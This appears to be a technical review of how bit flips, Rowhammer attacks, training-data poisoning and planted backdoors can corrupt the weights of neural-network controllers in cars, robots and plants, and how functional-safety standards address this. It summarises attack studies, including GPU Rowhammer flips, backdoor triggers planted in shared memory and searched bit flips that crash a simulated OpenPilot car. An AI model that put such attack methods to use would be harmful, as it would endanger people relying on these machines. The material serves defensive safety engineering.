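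Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce such flips on a separate graphics processor (GPU), NVIDIA's A6000 workstation card. They found eight flips in the part of the memory they tested. In the 16-bit number format they used, changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.1 becomes about 6,550. In the worst of 50 attempts per network, one such flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition networks from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Flips in less significant bits made almost no difference.

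The attack required the attacker to run code on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction switched off. The researchers found no flips on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. NVIDIA advised customers to switch error correction on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson, NVIDIA's family of embedded computers, among the products covered. Including Jetson seems to have been a precaution, as the published flips were on a workstation card.

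The same laboratory later produced flips that error correction could not repair (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *GPUThor*). On an A6000 without error correction, they counted about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same protected word. With error correction on, the flips caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset.

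The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting corrupted data, and a program could use that data in the meantime. A controller that issues a thousand commands a second would send about ten in that time.

*GPUThor* does not show altered network weights, but the researchers also gained administrator rights on the host computer after about four days of preparation on that particular card. An intruder with those rights could change the parameters, a reference stored on the same computer, and the program that compares them. Three other workstation cards of the same generation also had bit flips, but none of the tested cards with newer or different types of memory did. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to research computing centres, repeats NVIDIA's revised advice that error correction alone is not a complete defence.

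In many embedded computers, the main processor and GPU are on one chip and share memory. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) tested this arrangement on an Intel desktop processor. The attacking program ran on the main processor and changed weights that the GPU then used. This planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Across three image networks in two number formats, 88.9% of images with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer, while accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%. The altered weights remained in use for all later images. The attacker had to know the network and its software, examine that machine's memory in advance, and be able to pause the victim program.

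These conditions make it harder to attack a whole fleet. The weak cells are in different places in every memory chip. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), the reported success of earlier backdoor attacks was typically one favourable result on one device and did not carry over to other chips.

An attacker who only wants to break the network needs less knowledge. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) reduced the median accuracy of ten networks to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. They needed to know each network's structure and run a program on the same machine, but did not need the parameter values. The networks stored most of their parameters in 8 bits, and the attack targeted the few stored in wider formats, such as biases. It still worked when the victim kept retraining the network.

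In all these cases, comparing the running copy with a reference copy that the attacker can't reach would reveal the altered weights, but not a change to the program that uses them. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps (points where the program takes one of two paths) in a mathematical library, one at a time, while a network classified images. Reversing 85 of the jumps reduced accuracy and reversing another 148 caused a crash or a timeout, although the parameters were correct throughout. Neural network controllers therefore still need the program memory checks that conventional controllers already make.

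None of these experiments involved a vehicle or machine controller, and all of them began with hostile code already on the target computer. An outsider has no such code on a controller that runs only its manufacturer's software. But Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues describe how carmakers are moving more functions onto a few powerful computers, which makes it easier for hostile code to run on the same computer as a controller. For now, an attack would probably resemble Triton more than these experiments, because an intruder who can install files doesn't need Rowhammer.

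### Corruption before certification

Parameters can also be wrong before anyone assesses them. A defective processor, like those in the Meta and Google studies, can introduce a wrong number during training, and later training may correct the error or build on it. Someone can poison the training data, for example by relabelling pictures of one road sign as another, and careless labelling can have the same effect. An attacker with access to training can plant a backdoor like the one in *BridgeHammer*.

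In each case the fault is part of θ*, the certified parameters. The manufacturer calculates the reference from θ*, and every later comparison tests whether the running parameters θ′ equal θ*, so an exact copy of a poisoned network passes. A longer signature or more frequent checks would not help, and error-correcting memory would restore the poisoned values after an accidental bit flip. A comparison can find a backdoor that an attacker plants in memory after certification, but not the same backdoor planted during training.

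Comparing the network with one from a second training run does not usually reveal a problem, because training normally uses random starting values and a random order of examples, so even two runs without faults give different weights almost everywhere. A developer can try to make training exactly repeatable by fixing the random numbers and the order of the arithmetic. A second run on other hardware would then expose an error by a defective processor, but it would reproduce the effects of poisoned data exactly. A signature over the training data can show that nobody has altered the data since they were signed, but not that they were correct when they were signed.

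Only the evidence for the safety claim can then reveal the fault. Tests have a fair chance of finding damage that affects ordinary operation, because the assessor is testing the damaged network itself. Backdoors are much harder to find this way. If the trigger is a particular sticker on a road sign, a million test kilometres without that sticker don't show how the car would react to it. Abumandour and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the victim's network was trained securely or came from a trusted source. A manufacturer has to justify that assumption, especially if it starts from a network that another company trained.

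A parameter file can change after the tests but before the manufacturer calculates the reference signature from it. Every machine will then match the reference but run a network that nobody tested. The manufacturer can at least prevent this by recording the signature before the tests and checking that the tested and released copies both match it.

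## How much harm can one changed parameter do?

Most changes to a single parameter of a large network have no visible effect on the machine, but a few can send a car out of its lane in little more than a second. The effect depends on which bit changes, what the parameter does in the network and what the machine is doing at the time. A controller with two weights is small enough to work through by hand.

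### A controller with two weights

Many networks use a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. With it, a very small controller can treat positive and negative errors separately:

u = a·ReLU(e) − b·ReLU(−e)

Here e is the error and u the command. The weight a handles positive errors and b handles negative ones. Suppose that each command reduces the error by exactly its own size:

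e(k+1) = e(k) − u(k)

If a and b are both 0.5, the error halves at every step. An error of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1, and an error of −8 shrinks in the same way.

Now suppose the sign bit of a flips, changing a to −0.5. For a positive error e, the command is −0.5e and the next error is 1.5e. After five steps the error has grown by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Negative errors still halve, because the controller uses only b for them.

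A limit on the size of commands would not catch the first wrong command. For an error of 1, that command is −0.5, which the healthy controller sends for an error of −1. The fault can also stay hidden for a long time. If e is positive when a car has drifted to the left, and the slope of the road keeps pushing the car to the right, the controller never uses a. The car drives normally until a gust of wind pushes it to the left.

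### Which bit flips

A common 32-bit format stores a number as a sign (1 bit), an exponent (8 bits) and a fraction (23 bits). The exponent sets the power of two and the fraction sets the digits. These are some of the possible flips when a is 0.5:

| Bit that flips | New value of a | Positive error after one step |
|---|---|---|
| lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | half |
| highest fraction bit | 0.75 | a quarter |
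| lowest exponent bit | 1 | zero |
| second-highest exponent bit | 2.7×10⁻²⁰ | practically unchanged |
| top exponent bit | 1.7×10³⁸ | enormous and negative |
| sign bit | −0.5 | one and a half times as large |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a by about 6×10⁻⁸, and flipping the top exponent bit changes it by about 1.7×10³⁸. Of the 32 possible flips, 24 leave the controller correcting positive errors at least as fast as before. Six weaken the correction, and four of those nearly eliminate it. The remaining two flips are those of the top exponent bit and the sign bit.

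No actuator can carry out a command of 10³⁸, so the valve or steering motor would go to its limit. This fault is severe but easy to recognise, because an uncorrupted controller never produces such large numbers. Range restriction, a remedy covered in a later section, relies on this. The flipped sign bit is harder to recognise because it produces no unusual numbers.

Storing the weight in 8 bits prevents a flip from producing enormous values. Suppose the controller stores the whole number 50 and multiplies it by a scale of 0.01. In the usual 8-bit format the top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes 50 to −78 and a from 0.5 to −0.78. Positive errors then grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, or about 18 times in five steps, which is worse than the sign flip in the 32-bit version. The other seven flips leave a between 0.18 and 1.14, and the error still shrinks. No flip in the stored weight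 can change a by more than 1.28, but a flip in the scale can, because manufacturers often store the scale in a wider format.

Large networks behave differently from this example, because no single weight makes up half the controller. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, flipped bits in three image classifiers. They found that almost all the wrong answers caused by a single faulty weight came from flips of the top exponent bit, and none came from flips of fraction bits. The weights in these networks are close to zero, so the top exponent bit is always 0 and the next three are almost always 1. Flipping the top bit therefore makes the weight huge, while flipping one of the next three makes it smaller. A sign flip turns 0.02 into −0.02, which hardly matters in a sum of thousands of terms.

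However, an image classifier's answer for one picture does not affect the next picture. A controller's small errors can build up, so sign flips may do more harm in a control loop than they did in the classifiers.

### Random faults in two driving systems

*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the closed-loop driving of two systems in the CARLA driving simulator by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system for more than 250 car models that requires human supervision. Learning by Cheating is a research system that drives without a human. In both, conventional controllers turn a neural network's output into steering, throttle and braking.

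Before each simulated drive, the researchers flipped two bits in one 32-bit weight, and the car then drove with the altered network on a curved road in cloudy weather. They placed 1,000 faults at random. They also ranked the weights by importance and put faults in the top 500 and the top 50. The importance score was

(gradient × weight)²

The gradient is the rate at which the network's error on recorded driving changes as the weight changes. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero.

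For OpenPilot, a hazard meant following a slower car too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set distance at speed.

| Where the fault was | OpenPilot hazards | OpenPilot collisions, ahead / to the side | OpenPilot hand-overs to the driver | Learning by Cheating accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% | 0% |
| random weight | 2.6% | 0% / 0.1% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
| top 500 weights | 10.8% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 21.0% | 12% |
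| top 50 weights | 22.7% | 0.2% / 0.3% | 18.3% | 14% |

Every hazard in Learning by Cheating ended in an accident, because that system has no alerts or safety checks. Its accident rate for random faults is close to 1 in 16, which is also the share of random bit pairs that include the top exponent bit. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if that bit caused most of the damage, as it did in the image classifiers. In a separate test on the same system, single flips in exponent bits caused more hazards than double flips, and single flips in fraction bits caused the fewest, which is consistent with this explanation.

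OpenPilot had far fewer accidents, largely because it hands control to the driver when its checks find a problem. The most common alert meant that the planning software could not find a feasible path from the network's output. This alert appeared in 19.8% of drives with random faults but in only 4.0% of drives with faults in the top 50 weights, even though hazards were almost nine times as common in the second group. Faults in important weights seem to have produced feasible but unsafe paths more often.

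A hand-over counts as a good outcome in the simulator because it ends the network's control before a hazard occurs. On a road, it is good only if the driver is attentive and has enough time to take over. The 0.3% figure therefore describes OpenPilot with a competent driver. The 22.7% figure is closer to what the altered network does by itself, although it also excludes any hazards that a hand-over prevented.

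Schmedding and colleagues give 5,765,123,072 double-bit fault sites for OpenPilot's network, twice the correct number. This figure is the number of weights, 5,811,616, multiplied by 32 and then by 31, so it counts "bits 3 and 7" and "bits 7 and 3" as two faults. The correct count is about 2.9 billion for OpenPilot and about 10.5 billion, instead of 21.1 billion, for Learning by Cheating. The error does not affect the measured percentages.

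Even the smaller number is far too large to test completely. One of the 1,000 random faults in OpenPilot led to a collision, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.56%, or 16 million dangerous pairs.

### Faults that stay hidden

Engineers call a fault masked when it is present but does not change the result. Many of the random faults above were masked because they fell in weights with little influence. Other faults, like the flipped sign in the two-weight controller, can be masked only temporarily.

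Learning by Cheating provides an example of this second kind. Its network ends in four branches, for following the lane, turning left, turning right and going straight on at a junction, and the car uses only one at a time. Schmedding and colleagues put a fault in the left-turn branch. Only one of the five points that marked the car's path was wrong, but when the car turned left, it swung too wide and hit a wall. The fault would have had no effect on a drive without a left turn. OpenPilot uses all its layers for every image, so it has no unused branch where a fault could remain dormant.

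The design of a network can also prevent this kind of masking. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) describes a steering network with 253 parameters that drove a real tractor across a field. The network calculates one output for the current situation and another for its mirror image, and steers by the difference. Any changed parameter therefore affects the response to left drift and right drift equally. A fault that made the tractor steer the wrong way would show up on both sides, so it could not stay hidden as the flipped a did. The subtraction also cancels the output bias, a constant that the network adds at the end, so most flips in that parameter would have no effect.

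Two controllers in that work, both written by language models, each contained a pair of identical units with output weights of 10. Each pair acted as one unit with a weight of 20. Flipping the sign of one output weight would make the pair cancel out (10 − 10 = 0), so the second unit is no backup against this fault. The controllers also had terms that depend on the path's curvature. Curvature is zero on a straight line, so a damaged weight in such a term might not show until the next bend. These effects are inferred from the published design, since Oksanen did not inject faults.

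Because of masking, watching a machine run may not reveal a wrong weight. A car may drive well for a month with a wrong weight that has not yet affected its output. Comparing the stored bits with a reference finds the error whether or not it has had an effect.

### Chosen faults at dangerous moments

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for much more harmful faults in OpenPilot. Their software searched for pairs of bit flips that pushed the predicted path in a chosen direction, such as forwards or to the left. It then introduced the fault when that push would be dangerous, for example when the car was close to the one in front.

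The simulated car started at 35 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another car. The researchers tested four situations: a curved lane, a car ahead that slowed down, a car ahead that stopped, and another vehicle cutting in. They combined each situation with five kinds of fault (acceleration, steering left, steering right, and acceleration with each direction of steering) and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 drives.

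| Fault | When it began | Too close | Out of lane | Collision ahead | Collision to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| two random sign bits | random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| two sign bits in the top 50 weights | random | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| two sign bits in the top 20 weights | random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| two bits from the search | random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
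| two bits from the search | dangerous moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Each drive ended at the first collision, so the last two columns add up to the share of drives that ended in a crash. With searched and timed faults, that share was 85.5%. The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. The searched bits still caused a crash in 80.5% of drives when the timing was random.

Steering faults became dangerous fastest. When the fault pushed the car to the right, the hazard came after about 1.3 seconds and the collision after about 2.9 seconds. At 35 miles an hour, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.3 seconds. That time is a rough measurement of the fault-tolerant time interval for this fault. A check that takes two seconds would find the fault only after the car had left its lane. A driver would also have to react within 1.3 seconds.

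Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the work on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its parameters in 16 bits. They tested only two of the situations and only acceleration faults. The car followed too closely in 35% of drives, left its lane in 50% and hit the car ahead in 27.5%. None of these events occurred in drives without a fault. The newer version therefore has the weakness too, though this test was much smaller.

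### Why the earlier ranking found almost nothing

The newer experiments used, for comparison, the same ranking that had raised OpenPilot's hazards to 22.7% in the 2024 experiments. This time, faults in the top 50 weights were no more dangerous than no fault at all.

The most likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits when they used the older ranking. Their own search could also choose exponent bits, and it mostly chose exponent and sign bits. In the 2024 experiments, the two flips could fall anywhere in a weight. If their positions were random, about 44% of the pairs included at least one exponent bit.

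If a weight w has gradient g, setting the weight to zero changes the network's error by about −g·w, and reversing its sign changes the error by about −2g·w. The ranking therefore puts sign flips in a sensible order, but even the largest effect of a sign flip may be small in a network with millions of weights. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the weight so much that the gradient at the original value is a poor guide to the resulting error.

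Squaring the product also removes its sign, so a high score shows that a weight matters for the accuracy of the path but not whether a fault would push the car left, right or forwards. Two faults in important weights may partly cancel each other. The newer search measures the push in one direction and keeps the flips that increase it.

This affects how to read the paper's main claim, that the new method found 29.56 times as many dangerous faults as the best alternative. That number is the sum of the new method's two hazard rates, 42.25 and 76, divided by the same sum for sign flips in the top 20 weights, which is 4. Part of the difference comes from the better search and part from the choice of bits. Running the old ranking in the same situations with exponent bits allowed would show how much each contributes.

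### A worst case is not a probability

The 85.5% crash rate comes from 400 drives that repeated five kinds of fault, which the researchers had selected because they were harmful. The drives show how bad a fault can be, but they provide almost no evidence about what share of bit flips cause crashes or how often a fault that bad will occur.

Let h(i) be the chance that a fault at site i leads to an accident. Random injection estimates the average of h over all N sites, while a targeted search looks for the sites where h is largest. If only one pair among OpenPilot's 2.9 billion had an h of 0.855, it would raise the average by about 3 in 10 billion, and a thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it. There may be many such pairs, but a search that stops after finding a few cannot show how many there are.

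The average matters for stray particles, which strike regardless of what a bit does. It is nearly irrelevant for an intruder who can choose which bits to change, so the worst case matters there. The worst case also shows that a bad fault is possible, so engineers can't assume that a large network will absorb any single change. Converting the average into a failure rate for a safety standard also requires the rate at which bits flip, and a later section includes that calculation.

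The crash rates come from a simulator and could be higher or lower on the road. A real car has different tyres, delays and safety functions, and it encounters more situations than the four in the study. Zhao and colleagues list tests on real vehicles as future work.

### If the memory detects the fault

Both OpenPilot studies focused on double flips because ordinary error-correcting memory can detect but not correct them. Such faults are therefore realistic even in protected memory, but they could cause the simulated crashes only if detection were absent, or if the software ignored the error report or responded too late.

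Geissler and colleagues note that manufacturers often protect only selected blocks of memory because of the cost, so errors elsewhere may go undetected. Where memory is protected, the usual response to a double error is to stop the program. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider this inadvisable for safety-critical applications. If a car's driving network stops at 120 kilometres an hour, something else has to steer the car.

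The two flips also have to fall in the same protected word to escape correction. Zhao and colleagues let their search choose among 100 weights. If it placed the flips in two weights that were far apart in memory, error-correcting memory would repair each one as a single error.

Double errors are not necessarily rare, since *Aspis* cites field data showing that multi-bit faults are as common as single-bit faults in DDR4, a recent generation of working memory. Schmedding and colleagues found that triple flips, which the memory can fail to detect, caused more hazards in Learning by Cheating than double flips did.

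### Robots and drones

Experiments on robots show an even larger gap between random and chosen faults. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied networks with 8-bit weights that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In one set of simulated tasks, flipping three chosen bits reduced the success rate from 88% to 0% in 50 attempts. The rate was still 80% after 300 random flips.

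The type of network made a large difference. Networks that calculate a movement directly failed after one to five chosen flips. Networks that start from random noise and refine it into a movement in several small steps failed only after about 100 to 300.

Gao and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, controlled by a network of the second type, that had to put a block in a bowl. They used software to change the network's weights, imitating 100 bit flips. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original weights, 16 of 20 with random flips and none of 20 with chosen flips. The difference between 14 and 16 could easily be due to chance. The random flips were spread over all bit positions, while nearly all the chosen ones were in sign bits, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing the weights from the effect of choosing the bits.

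The authors attribute the complete failure after three flips partly to errors that accumulate over about 200 steps. A single flip was enough to cause complete failure in the longest tasks, which supports this explanation. Individual movements were also off by an average of 0.105, about 62% of the size of a typical movement (0.169). A test on recorded images would have revealed the error in each movement, but not that the robot would fail every time.

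A robot that fails its task by missing the bowl may simply stop in the wrong place without injuring anyone. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of dangerous motion, from an experiment that caused real hardware faults in the stored weights of a robot arm's network. The faults lasted until a restart. Of the corrupted copies, 59% produced invalid numbers that software could catch, while 33% produced erratic motion plans.

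Drones seem to tolerate many random errors. *BERRY* (2023) reports that the success rate of a simulated drone fell below 85% when low voltage corrupted more than 0.01% of bits. In a network the size of Figure's System 0, which has 320 million bits, 0.01% would be 32,000 flips. Stray particles would not cause that many between two restarts, but a drop in supply voltage might.

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in agents combining a planner with a low-level controller, the controller tolerated much higher error rates than the planner. The main test was in the video game Minecraft, and the errors were in the arithmetic, not the stored weights. This limits how far the result applies to parameter integrity, because a wrong weight, unlike an arithmetic error, stays in use.

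Some hardware faults change many weights together, so tests that flip only one or two bits may understate their effect. In the master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) disturbed the weights of a network that finds vehicles, lanes and drivable road in camera images. Faults that followed a row of weights or spread out from a point did more damage than isolated ones. Lane lines were the most sensitive output, which agrees with the strong effect of steering faults in OpenPilot. Munir did not connect the network to a simulated car, so the thesis does not show how many of these errors would have led to an accident.

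### Slower machines

None of these experiments involved a motor drive or a process plant. The arithmetic of the two-weight controller applies to any machine, but the length of a step varies. At Tesla's 36 cycles a second, five steps take 0.14 seconds, although a car's inertia would keep the real error from growing that fast. If a controller adjusted a valve every 15 minutes, as the operators of the butadiene tower did, five steps would take 75 minutes. An operator or an interlock would have a good chance of intervening, unless the plant was already near a limit when the fault appeared.

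## Which functional-safety measures carry over to a neural network?

A memory chip stores a weight and a program instruction in the same way, so most measures that keep a conventional controller's program intact also work for a neural network. The measures that fail are mainly those that require a person to understand what is stored. The table sorts ten common functional-safety measures.

| Measure | Does it carry over? | What it means for a neural network |
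|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | unchanged | the same codes, copies and write barriers, over a larger area |
| Version control | unchanged | more items to record, including the parameter file and preprocessing constants |
| Access control | unchanged | the parameter file needs the same lock as the program |
| Failure-rate budget | unchanged | the same arithmetic, with many more bits |
| Fault-effect analysis | adapted | samples and searches replace a complete list of faults |
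| Tool qualification | adapted | no correct output exists to compare a training tool's result with |
| Test coverage | adapted | operating conditions matter more than lines of code |
| Change-impact analysis | adapted | retraining affects all behaviour at once |
| Reading the code | no direct counterpart | proofs about the whole network are a partial substitute |
| Tracing a requirement to its implementation | no direct counterpart | the trace ends at the whole network |

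Most of the difficulty falls on the safety claim, and the identity claim is hardly affected.

### Measures that carry over unchanged

Doran, in *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications*, argues that running a trained network is largely like running any other program, so established protections apply. One is lockstep, in which two processors run the same code simultaneously while a circuit compares what they read and write, and the controller resets if there is a difference. Lockstep detects a wrong multiplication in a neural network just as it does in a PID controller. But if both processors read the same wrong weight from shared memory, they agree on the wrong answer, so the memory still needs its own error codes or copies.

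Lockstep is expensive with graphics processors because the manufacturer has to pay for two. Doran expects designers to compare only the results of two calculations instead. Timing is also less regular on these chips. When Doran ran a simple addition 300 times on one, the duration varied, which matters for a controller that has to deliver each command by a deadline.

**Version control.** A manufacturer has more to record for a neural network, including the training data and settings. Scholz and colleagues recommend new roles, such as data steward and model integrator, so that somebody is responsible for each item. The manufacturer also has to archive the certified parameter file, because training the network again may not recreate it. Doran trained the same network twice on similar platforms and got similar recognition rates but different mistakes.

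**Access control.** On the controllers that Triton attacked, anyone loading a new program needed a physical key. A parameter file needs the same kind of lock, even though it looks like data. Many plants let their own engineers adjust tuning constants, and could easily give a weights file the same permissions by habit. Nobody can predict the effect of editing one weight among millions, so there is no good reason to give site staff that access.

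**Failure-rate budgets** carry over without new theory, because a memory cell fails at the same rate whether it holds a weight or an instruction. They are harder to meet for a neural network because its weights fill more cells.

### Measures that need adapting

In **fault-effect analysis**, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the machine. For a PID controller with three 32-bit gains, they can try all 96 single-bit flips in an afternoon. OpenPilot's network has 5,811,616 32-bit weights, so there are about 186 million possible single-bit flips. Testing them all at one minute of simulated driving per flip would take one computer about 354 years.

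Engineers can test a random sample of bit flips, or group the flips by layer and bit position and test each group in a control loop. They also need a targeted search for the worst cases.

**Tool qualification.** Safety standards require confidence in any tool whose errors could end up in the product. A developer can check a compiler by comparing its output with the source program. Training has no equivalent check, because nobody knows in advance what the right weights are. Doran says a training tool for safety work would need deterministic, traceable output, which ordinary training, with its random choices, does not produce.

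In practice, much of the evidence has to come from testing the trained network instead of the tool. These tests can catch only errors introduced before they are run, so a conversion tool that changes the file afterwards needs its own check.

Developers of conventional software measure **test coverage**, the share of a program's statements and branches that their tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network. In the two-weight controller, one test with a positive error and one with a negative error run every line and both branches, whatever the weights are. In a large driving network, a single camera image may run almost all the code.

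The adapted measure is coverage of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work safely. Scholz and colleagues break this domain down, from the torque and speed limits of the whole motor drive to noise in the current sensors that feed the network. Fault-injection tests need to cover both fault locations and operating conditions, because testing a damaged left-turn branch shows little if the car never turns left during the test.

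**Change-impact analysis** lets an engineer find the parts of a conventional program that depend on a changed function and repeat only their tests. Retraining a neural network usually changes nearly every weight. Even retraining only the last layer can affect any output, because every output passes through that layer. Doran's two training runs show that networks with similar overall scores can make different mistakes, so the comparison between versions has to go situation by situation. Fault-injection tests also have to be repeated, because a bit error that was harmless in the old version may be dangerous in the new one.

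### Measures with no direct counterpart

Code review does not carry over directly to a neural network, because a reviewer who can spot a missing limit or a wrong sign in a program cannot do so in a list of six million numbers. The nearest substitute is formal verification, which mathematically proves a property of the network. Fink and colleagues describe how a requirement such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C" can be turned into a statement that a computer can check, namely that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

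The leading tools have proved such statements for networks with tens of thousands of ReLU units. But most tools examine only a small region around one input. A proof about the closed loop is harder because each command changes the next measurement. A reviewer learns more by reading very small networks, such as Oksanen's tractor controllers.

In conventional development, developers trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For a neural network, they can trace a requirement such as "stay in the lane" to training data, tests and the network as a whole, but not to specific weights, because no group of weights implements only that requirement.

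The A380's developers picked out a few critical values for extra protection, but developers of a driving network have no dependable way to do this, so the cautious choice is to protect all the weights equally. For OpenPilot's weights, error-correcting memory with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data would need about 23 million extra bits, while two additional copies would need 372 million.

### What the AI-specific documents add

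The most general document is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It considers three uses of AI: as part of a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions.

TR 5469 then grades AI by usage level. Applied to controllers, the levels might work out like this:

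| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of a safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically | a network that estimates rotor angle in a safety-relevant motor drive |
| A2 | part of such a system, but cannot make decisions automatically | a network that only diagnoses faults |
| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | an AI tool that tunes a conventional brake controller |
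| B2 | used only in development, with no automatic decisions | an AI tool that suggests test cases |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | a learned controller in a plant with separate interlocks |
| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it | a comfort function on an isolated part of the computer |

A second scale sorts the technology into classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, other methods, such as additional testing, can fill the gaps in those standards. For Class III, nobody can yet name a sufficient set of methods. A large driving network would probably be Class II at best.

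At usage level A1, a wrong weight can defeat the safety function directly, while at level C it can make demands on that function more frequent. Suppose a pressure trip fails once in 1,000 demands. With one demand every ten years, the expected rate is one failure in 10,000 years. If corrupted parameters cause ten demands a year, the rate rises to one failure in 100 years, even though the trip itself is as reliable as before.

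For now, process plants have little choice but to keep their learned controllers outside the safety function. Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the separate sensors, logic and valves that bring a plant to a safe state.

TR 5469 briefly addresses hardware and stored parameters. It has sections on AI hardware, vulnerability to random hardware failures, fault models, and protecting data and parameters, though the last takes up about one of its 73 pages. As a technical report, it offers guidance but doesn't set requirements.

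A successor, TS 22440, should go further. In *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry, the German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as requirements for use with existing functional-safety standards. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, the committees for AI and functional safety are writing the series together, and Part 2 will give guidance, including on how security threats affect safety. Part 3 will contain examples. It is at the committee-draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, *Artificial intelligence*. Manufacturers may find the draft examples useful, but an assessor can't certify anything against them.

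Road vehicles already have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024). It covers random hardware errors of AI elements, as well as systematic errors and poor outputs. It counts a trained model as an AI element, so a changed weight in a car's network is clearly within its scope. It also has sections on applying ISO 26262 to AI and on fault models.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for a full, multi-part standard, with definitions in Part 1 of *Road Vehicles* and general requirements in Part 2. Their scope refers only to "AI errors" and no longer names random hardware errors. Whether the new standard covers a flipped bit may depend on how Part 1 defines "AI errors".

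China is leading another automotive project, with project leaders from China and the United States. China's state broadcaster CRI reported the project's approval in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). The plan includes requirements for hardware safety, several levels of diagnosis, and redundancy. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. CRI does not give a project number, so it is unclear how the project relates to the ISO 8800 series.

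### How the standards divide up a motor drive

For the motor drive from Infineon and the Fraunhofer institute, Scholz and colleagues assign the computer that runs the network, and the code that prepares its inputs, to the older standard, ISO 26262. They assign training data and the choice of model to the newer ISO/PAS 8800. Under this division, the memory that holds a weight falls mainly under ISO 26262, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers whether the weight was a good one.

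The team used simulations to work out how large an error in the rotor angle the drive could tolerate. They added constant errors and noise to the angle and checked the motor's speed against two limits, a deviation of 2% and a duration of 10 milliseconds. From the results they chose a cautious tolerance of 3 degrees either way. They then disturbed the network's inputs in seven ways, including noise, missing readings and delays. For most of these, more than 95% of the estimates stayed within 3 degrees. The estimates were worse when the readings had a constant offset.

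None of these tests changed a weight, and a network that tolerates noisy inputs may still fail after one bit flip. But the 3-degree tolerance would be useful in a fault-injection test because it clearly defines a dangerous result. Such a test could be short, since the motor turns once every 10 milliseconds at 6,000 revolutions per minute.

The team also compared four detectors that look for unusual inputs, and none caught every kind of disturbance that mattered. Such detectors would also be a poor defence against wrong weights, because after a bit flip the inputs still look normal, at least until the wrong output has disturbed the motor.

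### A failure-rate budget for parameter memory

Engineers measure hardware failure rates in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For memory that holds parameters, the rate of dangerous failures that no check catches is

rate per megabit × size × d × (1 − c)

Here d is the dangerous fraction, the share of faults that could lead to harm, and c is the diagnostic coverage, the share of those faults that automatic checks detect in time.

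OpenPilot's weights take up about 186 megabits. At an illustrative rate of 1 FIT per megabit, the raw fault rate is 186 FIT. If every fault counts as dangerous (d = 1) and the checks detect 99% of them, about 1.9 FIT remain. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, the raw rate amounts to about 68 faults a year, of which the checks would miss fewer than one. After each of the other 67 or so faults, the car would still have to reload its parameters or reach a safe state.

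Part 5 of ISO 26262 sets these targets for random hardware failures:

| Grade | Dangerous failures, at most | Single-point fault metric, at least |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | 100 FIT (recommended) | 90% |
| ASIL C | 100 FIT | 97% |
| ASIL D | 10 FIT | 99% |

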